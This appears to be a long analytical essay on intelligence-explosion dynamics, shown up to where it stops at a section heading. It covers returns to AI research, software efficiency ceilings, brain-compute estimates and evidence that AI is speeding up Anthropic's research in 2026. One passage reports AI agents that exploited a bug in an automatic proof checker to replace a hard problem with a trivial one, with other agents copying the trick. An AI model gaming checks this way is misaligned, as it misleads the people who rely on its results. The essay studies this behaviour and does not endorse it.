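The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, although both computing power and the performance of the algorithms had grown exponentially. If designing AI is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence, I, bring only linear gains in its ability to design a better machine:

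dI/dt = k · log(I)

Intelligence then grows only slightly faster than linearly. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes about six times as long as going from 2 to 1,000. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design would show returns like these, but said that nobody could know for sure.

His conclusion depends on treating Elo as the measure of design ability. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 Elo points. Strength then rises by a factor of about 1.4 per doubling, or roughly as the square root of computing power. If design ability behaves like strength rather than Elo, the equation becomes dI/dt = k · √I, and intelligence grows with the square of time. If each doubling adds 120 points instead, strength also doubles, and growth is exponential.

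This changes not only the units but also how quickly a given machine can design its successor. We can't tell from the chess record whether research ability behaves more like Elo or more like strength.

Felten's chart does provide evidence on the narrower question of a barrier at human level. It begins in the 1980s, and the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If chess had become steeply harder for machines once they passed the best people, the line should have flattened after that, but it stayed straight. (Chess programs may still not be a field in which self-improvement would accelerate. Stockfish, already far stronger than any person, has an estimated r of 0.83.)

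In a more dramatic example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without any human games to imitate, and became superhuman at all three. A neural network suggested promising moves, a search looked ahead to find better ones, and the network was then trained to suggest the moves the search had found. The next search started from better suggestions, so it could find even better moves. This process didn't refer to human play, so the level of human skill had no special role in it.

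In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) looked for evidence in a case where general intelligence had improved. He first set out the argument for an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computation for linear gains in performance. If an AI invests w units of work and gets back only log(w), reinvesting the gain achieves almost nothing. An investment of 1,000 units returns 6.908, and adding that to the original investment raises the next return only to 6.915.

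Improvement doesn't seem to have become steeply harder during human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky adds that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much faster than ours.

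He calls the evolutionary comparison incredibly oversimplified. Part of the gain came from bigger brains, which resembles adding compute more than finding better algorithms, and natural selection works very differently from an engineering team. The evolutionary record also stops at human level, so we can't tell from it how hard improvement is past that point. Still, the record makes it less likely that improvement was already getting steeply harder as evolution approached human level.

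Bostrom suggests that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since we began to build one soon after our ancestors became capable of it. This is a reason to doubt that evolution stopped at human level because it had reached a limit. On that view, human level marks the point where technology became possible, and has little to do with how intelligent a system can be.

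### The end of human examples

Other arguments do give a reason to expect difficulty near human level, because they concern what AI learns from people. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman argues that AI will face several obstacles as it reaches the level of elite researchers. Text written by people can't easily teach a model to exceed them, and the easy improvements will already have been made. Complexity may also limit progress, if each increase in intelligence requires a mind to track many more facts and subtler connections. He compares this to rocketry, where reaching orbit from a planet moderately larger than Earth would be nearly impossible.

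Newman thinks full automation might multiply the research workforce by about 100, although limited compute would keep the company from testing all its ideas. He can imagine progress running at twice its old speed for several years, or self-improvement only maintaining the existing pace for a bit longer. He can also imagine progress either accelerating rapidly or slowing down once AI is well above human level.

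A workforce that large could produce a burst of progress even if his headwinds are strong. If software improves 3× a year and automation makes research 100 times as fast just as r falls to 0.5, progress slows from then on. Software still becomes 100 times as efficient in about 11 months, by which time its growth rate has fallen back to 3× a year. This calculation ignores the shortage of compute for experiments, which could make the burst much smaller. Steeply rising difficulty past human level is therefore stronger evidence against a long acceleration than against a single year of fast progress.

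AI could make up for a lack of human examples by producing its own training data, as AlphaZero did. *From AGI to ASI* describes how this could work for language models. A model spends extra computation on a problem and reaches a better answer than it would have given immediately, and developers train the next model to give that answer directly. Training models on their own unfiltered output can make them stop improving or get worse, so developers have to select the better answers. That is easy in Go, where the rules determine who won. The lack of human examples therefore matters most where nobody can reliably tell which answer is better.

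Computers can check answers automatically in maths and programming, but not in many other kinds of work. Ord points out that much recent progress came from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and that performance may plateau without them. Even unlimited effective compute might then leave an AI short of human ability in some areas. This is the clearest reason to expect capability to flatten while efficiency keeps rising.

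The problem gets worse above human level, because people can no longer judge the answers well or quickly enough. *From AGI to ASI* calls this the evaluation problem and treats the lack of a practical test for general superhuman intelligence as unsolved. Tests can fail even in maths. The paper describes a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, which suggests that AI could help police such tests if people give it a reliable way to do so.

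AI software research has an advantage over many fields because researchers can train a model and measure the result. However, if a company can measure loss and test scores but not good judgement, automated research may keep improving the scores without improving judgement much.

*From AGI to ASI* lists seven possible obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence, along with ways in which developers might overcome them.

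| Obstacle | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Too little good data | Synthetic data, simulations and learning from interaction |
| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks trained in today's way prove insufficient | Gradual changes to the method, or a new one |
| Research gets harder | AI that needs fewer experiments and finds better hypotheses |
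| AI can't form new concepts of its own | Learning from raw experience, or large groups of AI systems |
| No good tests of superhuman ability | AI that helps to write tests and give feedback |
| Governments or companies deliberately slow down | Commercial pressure and international rivalry |

The obstacles involving data, concepts and tests are clearly connected to human level. The others could slow AI at any stage. The report doesn't predict which will matter most, and treats the size of each as an open research question. It considers a plateau at or near human level unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together.

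The report's most speculative argument, which it calls the abstraction barrier, is about concepts. Today's models learn from ideas people have already put into words. According to the report, a model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. An AI that had to form new concepts from raw observations might also have to test them in the physical world, which would limit it to the speed of experiments.

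No scientist before Newton could have reached general relativity by reading alone either. The theory took centuries of new observations and mathematics, so the thought experiment doesn't clearly show a difference between AI and people. Even if the barrier is real, it may matter less for AI software, where researchers can do most experiments on a computer.

Bostrom argued that improvement might be easier near human level. Once an AI could read well, it could quickly absorb the world's libraries and the internet. If people discovered the right software late, there might also be plenty of hardware ready to run it. Both arguments are now much weaker, because current models learned from a large part of the internet long before they could do all of a researcher's work, and the largest AI companies already use enormous amounts of compute. His more general point still stands. Progress can accelerate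 even as difficulty rises, as long as AI adds to the research effort faster than the difficulty grows.

### Proofs and research tasks in 2026

AI has now solved mathematical problems that human experts had not, so the models had no finished human solution to imitate. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of computer science. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *From AGI to ASI* also lists an AI-written Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can become infinite in finite time.

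This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only recombine existing knowledge and will stop at the human level, at least in fields with reliable checks. The result that Fortnow describes also bears on the fizzle argument. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the problem's size. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method for which the amount grows more slowly than exponentially, though it may still grow very quickly. An internal Claude model found the core of the method without human input.

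The proofs are much weaker evidence of how steeply difficulty rises. Measuring that would require knowing how much more research and compute each step in difficulty took, including failed attempts, and a list of successes doesn't contain this information. It is also hard to rank problems by their difficulty for AI, since a problem can go unsolved for decades because people overlooked one unusual construction.

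AI models look less capable in Epoch AI's tests of ordinary research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capability index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

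The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious weakness if developers want models to select training data for their successors, because a model that can't recognise better work can't pick the examples that would train the next one to produce it.

One would expect this contrast with mathematics if progress depends on reliable feedback. But it doesn't show that improvement gets harder above human level, because the models are still below human level on these tasks. There is also little sign of a plateau yet. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. If the scores from the two rounds are comparable, the best result rose by 17 points in about a month.

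Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, ran a test closer to the loop itself. They asked whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The best AI attempts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

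Weak feedback can't fully explain this, because the agents could measure whether their techniques worked. They seem to have lacked good enough ideas, or the judgement to develop them. But this early version of the test used a single technique, and a published success is a demanding standard, since most ideas that human researchers try don't work well enough to publish. A typical human attempt might also fall far short.

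METR's evaluations show no general slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models made fast gains in November in the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. If that continues, researchers may struggle to tell whether capabilities have leveled off or the tests can no longer detect gains.

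## How much room for better algorithms is left above human level?

Even if research stays productive well past human level, software can't improve forever. No program could make a pocket calculator reason like a leading scientist. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the ceiling on software efficiency limits how far it can go. If r were 2 but the best possible software were only ten times as efficient as the software that first automated AI research, a software intelligence explosion would end after just over three doublings of efficiency. If the ceiling were a trillion times the starting point, there would be room for about 40 doublings.

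### The comparison with the human brain

The most detailed estimate of that room comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from an AI that could replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, about 11 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and compare this with the computation in a human brain over about 30 years of learning:

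10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

10²⁸ / 10²⁴ = 10⁴

On these figures, a person learns with a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the AI, so developers could make training at least 10,000 times as efficient. The comparison assumes that the trained AI does as much research per operation as a human expert's brain. Davidson and Houlden describe this calculation as "very toy".

The room left for better algorithms depends on how much compute the first automated researcher needs. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) put the gap in learning efficiency between models and people at 100,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold, because it assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people.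 Astra's estimated training compute is about a hundredth of what Forethought assumed for GPT-6. If a model trained with that amount could do a researcher's work as efficiently as a brain, the gap would be only about 1,000-fold.

The figure for the brain is even less certain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough with the right software.

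| Brain (FLOP per second) | 30 years of learning (FLOP) | Gap from a 10²⁸ FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1,000,000× |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10,000× |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | 1,000× |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 100× |

Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. If it takes exactly that much, the AI would already learn 100 times as efficiently as a person.

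Davidson and Houlden allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's compute would produce that spread by itself, so their range leaves no room for uncertainty about the training run.

Later work hasn't narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still relies on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. It explains that the brain doesn't do arithmetic on numbers, so any figure depends on what one chooses to count as an operation, such as each time a neuron could fire or each time a connection between neurons could. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and says the question has no canonical answer.

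The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. Leaving it out is reasonable if evolution is analogous to research, which finds a learning method, rather than to training, which applies one. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so any learning method it encodes is compact, though not necessarily easy to find.

### How far could AI surpass the brain?

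People don't learn as efficiently as physics allows, so Davidson and Houlden add further gains. Each is an estimate of how much better a learning system could do without some limitation of human brains or human lives.

| Human limitation | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| People don't live long enough to train such a large brain fully | 10–100,000× |
| Much of what people learn has nothing to do with their work | 3–10× |
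| Teaching material could be far better | 3–300× |
| Signals travel slowly, and each connection adjusts using only local information | 3–100× |
| Nobody has all the genetic variants that favour intelligence | 3–10× |
| Evolution searches blindly and can miss better learning methods | 3–30× |
| People have to coordinate through language | 3–10× |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000×, or four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high figures gives 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10, partly because they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives the full range:

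lower end: 2 + 4 = 6 orders of magnitude

upper end: 6 + 10 = 16 orders of magnitude

They estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this much progress would take 6 to 16 years at that pace.

The largest gain in the table is also one of the most questionable. It comes from applying the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to the brain, treating its 10¹⁴ connections as parameters and assuming a person takes in one piece of data per second. The brain would then need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data but get only 10⁹, two million times too few. Davidson and Houlden report a calculation that a better balance between size and data would save about 4.5 orders of magnitude of compute if the Chinchilla formula applied to brains.

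A second of sight and sound surely contains more than one word's worth of information, and the formula comes from experiments on text models. Taken literally, the formula would also mean that a well-balanced system could match an adult brain after about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, a ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Davidson and Houlden instead interpret the gains as greater capability from the same training compute, and think there is much less room to reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. They acknowledge that the brain may follow a very different scaling law, in which case both gains could be much smaller.

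Davidson and Houlden also give a reason to doubt their total: it would far exceed any gain on record. The middle of their range is 11 orders of magnitude, while the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models between 2014 and 2023 is a little over four. *GATE* sets a much lower default ceiling of 100,000 times the efficiency at the start of its simulation, with a range from 50 times to 100 million times, and calls it highly speculative.

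The brain comparison is decent evidence that software can improve by a few more orders of magnitude, because brains show that far more efficient learning is physically possible. The evidence for ten or more orders of magnitude is weak, since it depends on multiplying several guesses.

### What happens as the ceiling gets closer

Progress would probably slow before it stopped. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1. This happens after software has completed a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between its starting level and the ceiling, where r₀ is the starting value of r.

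The table shows how much software efficiency would improve before that point. Davidson and Houlden's median for the starting r is 1.2, and their highest value is 3.6.

| Starting r | Share of the distance covered | Ceiling 6 orders away | Ceiling 11 orders away | Ceiling 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 10× | 70× | 460× |
| 2 | 50% | 1,000× | 320,000× | 100 million× |
| 3.6 | 72% | 22,000× | 90 million× | 360 billion× |

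If r starts only slightly above 1, the acceleration can't last long, even if the ceiling is very distant. The ceiling also affects r's starting value. Davidson and Houlden lowered their median estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2 because they expect software to get closer to the ceiling before AI automates the research.

Software progress would look different if it stopped abruptly at a ceiling than if it slowed gradually on the way there. Suppose the ceiling is ten doublings away (about 1,000×), r starts at 2, the first doubling takes 12 months, and adding researchers in parallel causes no loss of efficiency. With an abrupt stop, r stays at 2 until software reaches the ceiling, while with a gradual slowdown it falls by 0.2 with each doubling.

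| Gain in software efficiency | Time if r stays at 2 | Time if r falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 32× | 34 months | 38 months |
| 256× | 38 months | 58 months |
| 512× | 39 months | 7 years |
| 1,024× | 40 months | 42 years |

The two cases are hard to tell apart for the first three years, so the early acceleration would be little evidence of which one was under way. After that, the gradual case takes decades to reach a level that the abrupt case reaches in months.

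*GATE* uses another gradual rule, which multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance still left, measured in orders of magnitude. With a ceiling ten orders away, software that had covered eight of them would improve at a fifth of the rate it otherwise would. Ord suggests a damping term like the one that turns exponential growth into an S-curve:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. With this equation, growth at the same point, two orders of magnitude below the ceiling, would still be at 99% of its full rate. On a logarithmic scale, growth along an ordinary S-curve therefore stops almost abruptly.

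Nobody knows which shape is right. Davidson and Houlden say their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall much sooner if large improvements need experiments too big for the available chips, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

### Several possible ceilings

So far "the ceiling" has meant the best software anyone could ever write. Ord argues that an intelligence explosion could stop well below that ceiling, and that different explosions might stop at different levels.

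Progress might stall early because of limitations in the starting AI. Training data could be the next limit, because the available data lack a lot of information about many subjects, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words. A system could then be very intelligent and still lack skills it had no way to learn. The algorithmic paradigm is a further limit, since even the best possible neural network might get far less out of a given amount of compute than some other kind of system would.

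Davidson and Houlden's range includes gains from fundamentally better learning methods, so its upper limit is higher than that of any single paradigm. If today's methods reach their limit after two orders of magnitude of improvement, AI would have to discover a new approach before progress could continue. Their model assumes smooth progress and doesn't include such an interruption.

The current chip paradigm also has a limit, which Forethought estimates at about 200 times today's energy efficiency. Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, would allow an improvement of about a million times, and computers that avoid erasing information might improve even more.

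The next limits are on resources. Forethought estimates that AI could use about 300,000 times as much energy as it did in early 2025 if people captured far more sunlight on Earth and gave AI a much larger share of the electricity. Capturing all of the sun's output would multiply that by another billion. Ord points out that the sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and that expanding beyond it would be slow.

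The last ceiling is on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, could lose a game stacked against it, and couldn't reliably predict chaotic systems. Ord thinks people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would continue all the way to this ceiling, and so picture the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

### Could an explosion end within a factor of ten?

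Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only explosion would come close to these ceilings. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they say that if the elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing also held for AI research, a shortage of compute would stop an explosion before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

They don't show how they got that figure, and Davidson says in his reply for Forethought that he isn't sure where it comes from. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. An elasticity of 0.7 limits research to about five times its old speed. Suppose research reaches that speed immediately and r is 1.4, the estimate for computer vision. Because ideas get harder to find as software improves, the fivefold advantage is gone once software has improved by a factor of 5^1.4, or about 9.5.

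| Greatest possible speed-up of research | Gain before progress is back to its old pace |
|---|---|
| 5× | 9.5× |
| 32× | 130× |
| 100× | 630× |

In the first row, software that had been improving threefold a year would improve 9.5-fold in about a year, then progress more slowly than it did before automation. Further rapid progress would require more chips.

Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and that the evidence is too poor to rule out a value of 1 or more. They still think a software-only explosion should be treated as unlikely by default. They also point out that better programming tools had already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it, though they made this observation in early 2025.

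Davidson mainly replies that the low limits on speed are implausible. He finds it hard to believe that unlimited superintelligent researchers couldn't make progress at least ten times as fast as people do now, and even a limit of 30 times seems low to him. He adds that labour can in principle replace compute completely, because enough AI researchers could work through a neural network's calculations in their heads. That would be extremely wasteful in practice, so it is weak evidence about the elasticity a real company would face.

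Davidson and Epoch disagree less than it first appears. Davidson expects compute to become a serious limit after a few orders of magnitude, and says it's hard to know whether he disagrees with Epoch's overall conclusion. Davidson and Houlden's model can't resolve the disagreement, because they assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which rules out any fixed limit on the speed of research. If the true value is a little lower, a company with a fixed stock of chips would probably run short of compute for experiments long before it ran out of possible improvements.

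## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Arguments about ceilings and bottlenecks mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. By 2026 AI was doing some of the research, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI was the main reason. The assessment led several forecasters to predict earlier dates.

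### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

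The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide.

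METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

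Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August, the company reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

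Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of two as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In November, Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

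### What "well-specified tasks" leaves out

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can now carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A well-defined task has a clear goal and a way to tell whether the result is right, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Much of a senior researcher's work isn't well defined, such as choosing which problem to study or deciding whether an odd result deserves a large training run. According to the report, people at OpenAI still make these decisions.

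METR found a similar division at Anthropic, where AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did see signs that it might soon.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths from inside OpenAI and Google with the time horizons predicted from the same models' capability scores. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the predictions are 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which suggests that the models' usefulness in real research is growing more slowly than their scores. A constant gap wouldn't affect the measured acceleration, because actual and predicted task lengths would still grow at the same rate.

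### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's own figures look much larger than a doubling. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor autonomously.

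These percentages don't convert directly into faster progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes the share of work that AI does from "serial labour acceleration", which is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work to be equally productive without AI. AI could do 90% of the work and still give much less than a tenfold acceleration, partly because people spend time learning enough about a task to hand it over. Some of the work may also be low-value work that nobody would have done without AI.

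Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. METR (2026) judged that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk because its sample was small and its questions were too coarse. In one of METR's earlier experiments, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with the tools than Anthropic's staff. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their gain from a new model, Mythos Preview, at about 4×, while Greenblatt's best guess was 1.55×.

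METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried in July 2026 to work from output instead. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that total output depends equally on code and everything else:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If AI helps only with code, a researcher's output rises by √8, or about 2.8×.

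One might expect the answer to depend on how well extra code can replace other work, but it barely does. Suppose code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5. Researchers would then shift their time to other work, so the total amount of code could have risen eightfold only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast. This would free enough time to make researchers 2.75 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and AI need only have made it 4.8 times as fast. They would then be 2.9 times as productive. (The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code output has grown by about e², or 7.4×.)

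The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to 2.3–2.7×. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough figure from METR's earlier experiment, the estimate falls to about 1.8–2.1×. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing one project's results. And more code may not lead to better ideas. One reader replied to Kwa that faster coding let teams test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

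Kwa settles on an estimate of about 2.5×, from coding agents alone. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, including the one about how much time researchers spent coding before AI.

To allow for experiment compute, Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula:

research speed = labour speed-up^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt takes a further step, because he attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the research,

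overall speed-up = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

The table applies both formulas to several estimates of the labour speed-up.

| Labour speed-up | Research speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Greenblatt, spring 2026) | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 2.5× (Kwa, July 2026) | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 4× (Anthropic staff, spring 2026) | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 5.3× | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| 12× (Anthropic staff, informally, autumn 2026) | 3.9× | 2.9× |

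The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a labour speed-up of about 21× if the exponent is 0.3 and about 3.7× if it is 0.7.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. If capabilities are improving twice as fast and training compute is growing no faster than before, the pace of software progress must have more than doubled. She estimates that it has risen 2–3×. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have become 4–9 times as fast. Researchers have also been using up the easier ideas faster, so she thinks the labour speed-up needed by now may be about 10×. She calls this figure very uncertain, though it is close to the staff's informal estimate of 12×.

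Kwa's method gives a similar result with newer data. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Taking the square root of 45 gives a labour speed-up of 6.7×, which in Greenblatt's formulas makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast. But the method is much less reliable for such a large increase, because the two effects no longer cancel. An elasticity of 0.5 gives a labour speed-up of 3.7×, and one of 2 gives 12×. Code output also seems to have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, which makes it more likely that much of the new code has little value.

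### Other explanations for the faster trend

Capability scores had already accelerated once, before AI agents could have helped much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well it predicted the later ones.

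Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index of maths tests. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved 2–3 times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating fitted almost as well, so the data can't show whether the faster pace was steady or still increasing.

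The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at tasks like these. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover maths and programming, where computers can check the answers. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models to compare against.

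In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, whether METR had found the same acceleration arriving late. The 2024 break in the industry's trend came from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when they had one of about the same size. If coding agents caused the second break, it is odd that each company seems to have sped up only once.

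This would help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier trend. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration, but the evidence for that judgement is mostly secret. Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which is a hint that the leading edge may be speeding up again. If OpenAI's models also start to improve faster than they did in 2025, late adoption of reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

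A larger training run could also explain part of the jump. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent acceleration with Mythos was most likely due to either chance or an unusually big increase in compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. He estimated that AI was then speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, too little to account for the jump.

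Later data make it less plausible that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that one could argue this from public models alone, but that the argument fails when METR's chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits them quite well. On that reading, progress did speed up, but 1.9 overstates the lasting change because it includes a one-off gain.

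More hiring could also explain the acceleration. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor. Steady growth in staff wouldn't make progress accelerate, though, because the company was also growing in the earlier period. Hiring would have had to speed up, or the new recruits would have had to be unusually good.

Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, and these are the skills the company has worked hardest to improve. Many of the index's benchmarks are also close to saturation, so small differences in scores matter more. There is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence that the rate of improvement has fully doubled. Outsiders also have to trust METR's account of how much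 of the change is due to AI.

### What a speed-up reveals about r

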